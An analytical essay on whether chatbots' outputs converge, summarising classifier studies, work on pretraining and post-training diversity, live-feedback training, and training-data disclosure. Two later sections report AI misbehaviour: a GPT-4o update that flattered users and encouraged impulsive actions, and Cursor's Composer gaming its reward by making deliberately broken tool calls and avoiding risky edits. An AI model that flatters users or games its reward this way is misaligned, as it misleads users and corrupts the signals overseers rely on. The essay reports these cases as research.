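In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It correctly identified which chatbot wrote a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

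Accuracy on a pair of models also puts a lower limit on the total variation distance between them. If the two models write equal numbers of answers to the same prompts, and d is the distance between their answers averaged over those prompts, then

best possible accuracy = (1 + d)/2

The classifier distinguished GPT-4o from Claude 99.3% of the time, so the distance between them was at least about 0.99. By this measure, the two models had hardly converged.

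Much of the difference is in style. The five-way classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of every answer, and 73.1% when they kept only formatting such as headings and bullet points. The content differs too, since accuracy was still 58.1% after another model summarized each answer in a paragraph.

Two models can express the same ideas and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose both compare time to a river in 90% of their answers and to a thief in the rest, but one begins every answer with "Certainly" and the other never does. The distance between their complete answers is 1, while the distance between their choices of metaphor is 0.

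Post-training hasn't obviously made models harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished four open-weight assistants with 96.3% accuracy and their base versions with 87.3%. If similar feedback were making assistants alike in every respect, we might expect the reverse. But the assistants and base models answered different kinds of prompts, and assistants use a lot of formatting, which helps to identify them.

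### What example answers contribute

Models from different companies could resemble each other for several reasons. Their pretraining text overlaps, and their developers may fine-tune them on the same instruction data or on outputs from the same stronger model. Users of different models may also reward the same answers. Some products also share a base model. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that the coding model Composer 2.5 uses the same open checkpoint as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

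Sun and colleagues ran two small experiments that help separate the effect of the base model from that of the example answers. In the first, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The lower limit on the distance between them therefore fell from 0.93 to about 0.20, although a better classifier might have found more differences. In the second experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. The classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time.

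The classifier could not easily distinguish different base models once they were trained on the same examples, but it could easily distinguish versions of one base model trained on different examples. The example answers seem to matter more than the base model, at least for the features that the classifier detects. UltraChat is both shared instruction data and another model's output, so the experiments can't separate the effect of sharing data from the effect of training on a model's output.

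Another test hints that commercial models have also picked up ChatGPT's habits. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on five models, leaving out Grok, and it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. When they left out Claude or Gemini instead, the classifier also attributed many of the missing model's answers to ChatGPT. This would fit with developers training on ChatGPT's outputs, or on web pages that contain them. However, the classifier had to choose one of the five models, so the test shows which of them Grok most resembles but not how closely.

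### How much comes from pretraining

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn their repetitive answers in pretraining and that post-training mainly brings them out. They first gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to versions of four open models saved after each stage of post-training. The table shows the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request.

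| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers were already strikingly alike after supervised fine-tuning and that later stages made them only modestly more so. Ranking the requests by how uniform their answers were gave nearly the same order at each stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

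The conclusion fits OLMo better than Tülu. DPO added about 0.03 to the OLMo models' similarity but about 0.09 to the Tülu models'. After fine-tuning, the Tülu models' similarity was also close to the 0.70–0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. That baseline comes from other models and only half of the requests, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, the Tülu models' ideas still varied a good deal before DPO, and preference training caused much of the narrowing.

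Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning creates these habits or only reveals them. They trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a …". None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons under study. The trained model still clearly favoured particular comparisons for most topics, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. These presumably came from pretraining, since the fine-tuning data didn't contain them.

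In separate runs, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the model's already most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of outputs, depending on the topic, and the average over the five topics rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in only 1–12% of outputs. The model didn't adopt implausible comparisons with food, such as "time is a sandwich", from a single example, even though the test prompt was identical to the one in training. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies.

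Fortier and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning can amplify a habit but not introduce one. Their result with repeated copies supports only the weaker claim that an unlikely habit needs more examples. Seven copies made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data, although the model trained on them 98 times over 14 passes. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples. A habit that appears in a few percent of a widely used set might well spread to every model trained on it, much as GPT-3.5's refusals spread through WildChat in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

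The last experiment used base models without fine-tuning. Their answers varied when the prompt was just the start of a metaphor, but became much more uniform when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's reply might. This suggests that strong preferences exist before post-training, at least for metaphors, the only task tested.

Models that each give a narrow set of answers can still disagree with each other. With the assistant-like opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 7B compared it to a thief in 85%. OLMo could therefore have chosen a river in at most 15% of its answers, so the distance between the two models' choices was at least 0.72. The models did agree on other topics, with Llama, OLMo and Qwen3 8B all most often comparing doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

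Pretraining doesn't fully determine the favourite either. Llama's favourite changed on three of the five topics between the assistant-like prompt and the fine-tuned model. For language, for example, it changed from a bridge to a map. Base models also chose more comparisons with things like seeds and fog when the prompt contained nature metaphors. Pretraining seems to supply several likely answers, and the prompt and later training help select among them.

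It isn't clear how pretraining produces these preferences. Fortier and colleagues didn't analyse the pretraining text in detail, but in a preliminary check they found that frequency in that text doesn't by itself predict which comparison wins. They also suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because its pretraining text may have included more assistant-like examples. If so, some of what looks like the influence of pretraining could be imitation of earlier assistants.

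### How much comes from the later stages

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give more weight to the choice of training data. They compared three versions of OLMo 3 7B built from the same base model, measuring how much the meanings of 16 answers to the same prompt varied, averaged over 15 tasks. The "Think" version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO. The "Instruct" version lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

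Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the training examples. The Think model learned from the outputs of only two other models, while the Instruct model's examples came from several sources, including three generations of GPT models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the diversity that model had lost. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and dataset.

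These findings conflict less with Fortier and colleagues' than they seem to. A base model's answers are varied until something prompts it to act as an assistant, so part of the diversity loss that Karouzos and colleagues measured in fine-tuning may be the effect of preferences the model already had. Some of the loss is also an improvement. On a programming test, only 38% of the lost diversity reflected less variety among correct answers, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes.

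None of these studies measured the effect of shared deployment feedback, because their preference training used fixed datasets. However, Jiang and colleagues identify one way feedback could make models more alike. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. Agreement was weaker among answers that people liked about equally, so a reward model may score one of several equally popular answers much higher than the others. If different companies' reward models happened to score the same answer highest, their assistants would move towards it even though users had no such preference. But reward models also inherit different values from their base models, which could make the assistants less alike.

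### Models that learn from live feedback

The best-documented case of user ratings changing a major chatbot is the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that adding a reward based on users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

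Before release, the update looked good in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement includes a measurement of how much the ratings alone contributed.

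Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains on user reactions far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version of its coding model Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. For Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor reports that collecting data from a new version takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

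Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken tool calls, so the model learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward.

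These reports are good evidence that live feedback can change a model within days or hours. But each compares a model only with its own earlier version, while convergence depends on its distance from other models. Suppose an update raises a chatbot's rate of flattering answers from 20% to 40%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 10 if a rival's rate is 50%, but grows from 10 points to 30 if the rival's rate is 10%. Neither OpenAI nor Cursor reports how its updates changed the distance to a competitor's model.

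Two models can also improve equally on the same reward by changing their behaviour in different ways. A rival coding tool could get users to keep more of its edits by making only small, safe ones, whereas Composer did so by writing better code. Cursor trains on users' responses to the current version's outputs, so a rival that did the same would learn from different examples. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work, which could make even one company's models diverge.

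User feedback could plausibly make different models converge on flattery, since users of many chatbots probably reward it. But the result still depends on what each company does with the ratings. After an update made its model more flattering, OpenAI undid much of the change within days by editing the model's instructions and then restoring the earlier version. A company less concerned about flattery might have kept the update.

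### What companies disclose

Public records can't fill the gap, because companies say little about where feedback goes. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six leading US developers and found that all of them train on users' chats by default, and most require users to opt out if they object. Stanford University (2025) reports that Anthropic had only just adopted this default for Claude. But outsiders can't tell from permission to train on chats whether a company uses them as example answers, turns users' reactions into rewards, or does both.

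*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, though part of the fall may reflect changes in the companies included and the scoring criteria. Training data and the use of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

European rules now require somewhat more disclosure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must state whether they trained a model on data from user interactions and describe the type of data and the services it came from. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares the summaries for 11 models from seven providers. OpenAI and Meta both reported using user data, but providers only have to state whether they used a source, not how much data came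 from it, and nobody audits their answers. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models for which the lab could find no summary.

Even a complete summary may not distinguish one update from the next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a single description of the training data for that model and all later releases in its lifecycle. If user ratings substantially changed a later release, the summary wouldn't have to show it.

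Researchers who saw two chatbots grow more alike after a series of updates would struggle to say why, because they usually don't know whether ratings from one product train another, how much ratings count relative to other rewards, or whether two companies buy preference data from the same supplier. A company could answer part of the question by training two versions of an update, one with the ratings and one without, and measuring how much each differs from competitors' models. It could publish those measurements without releasing any user data.
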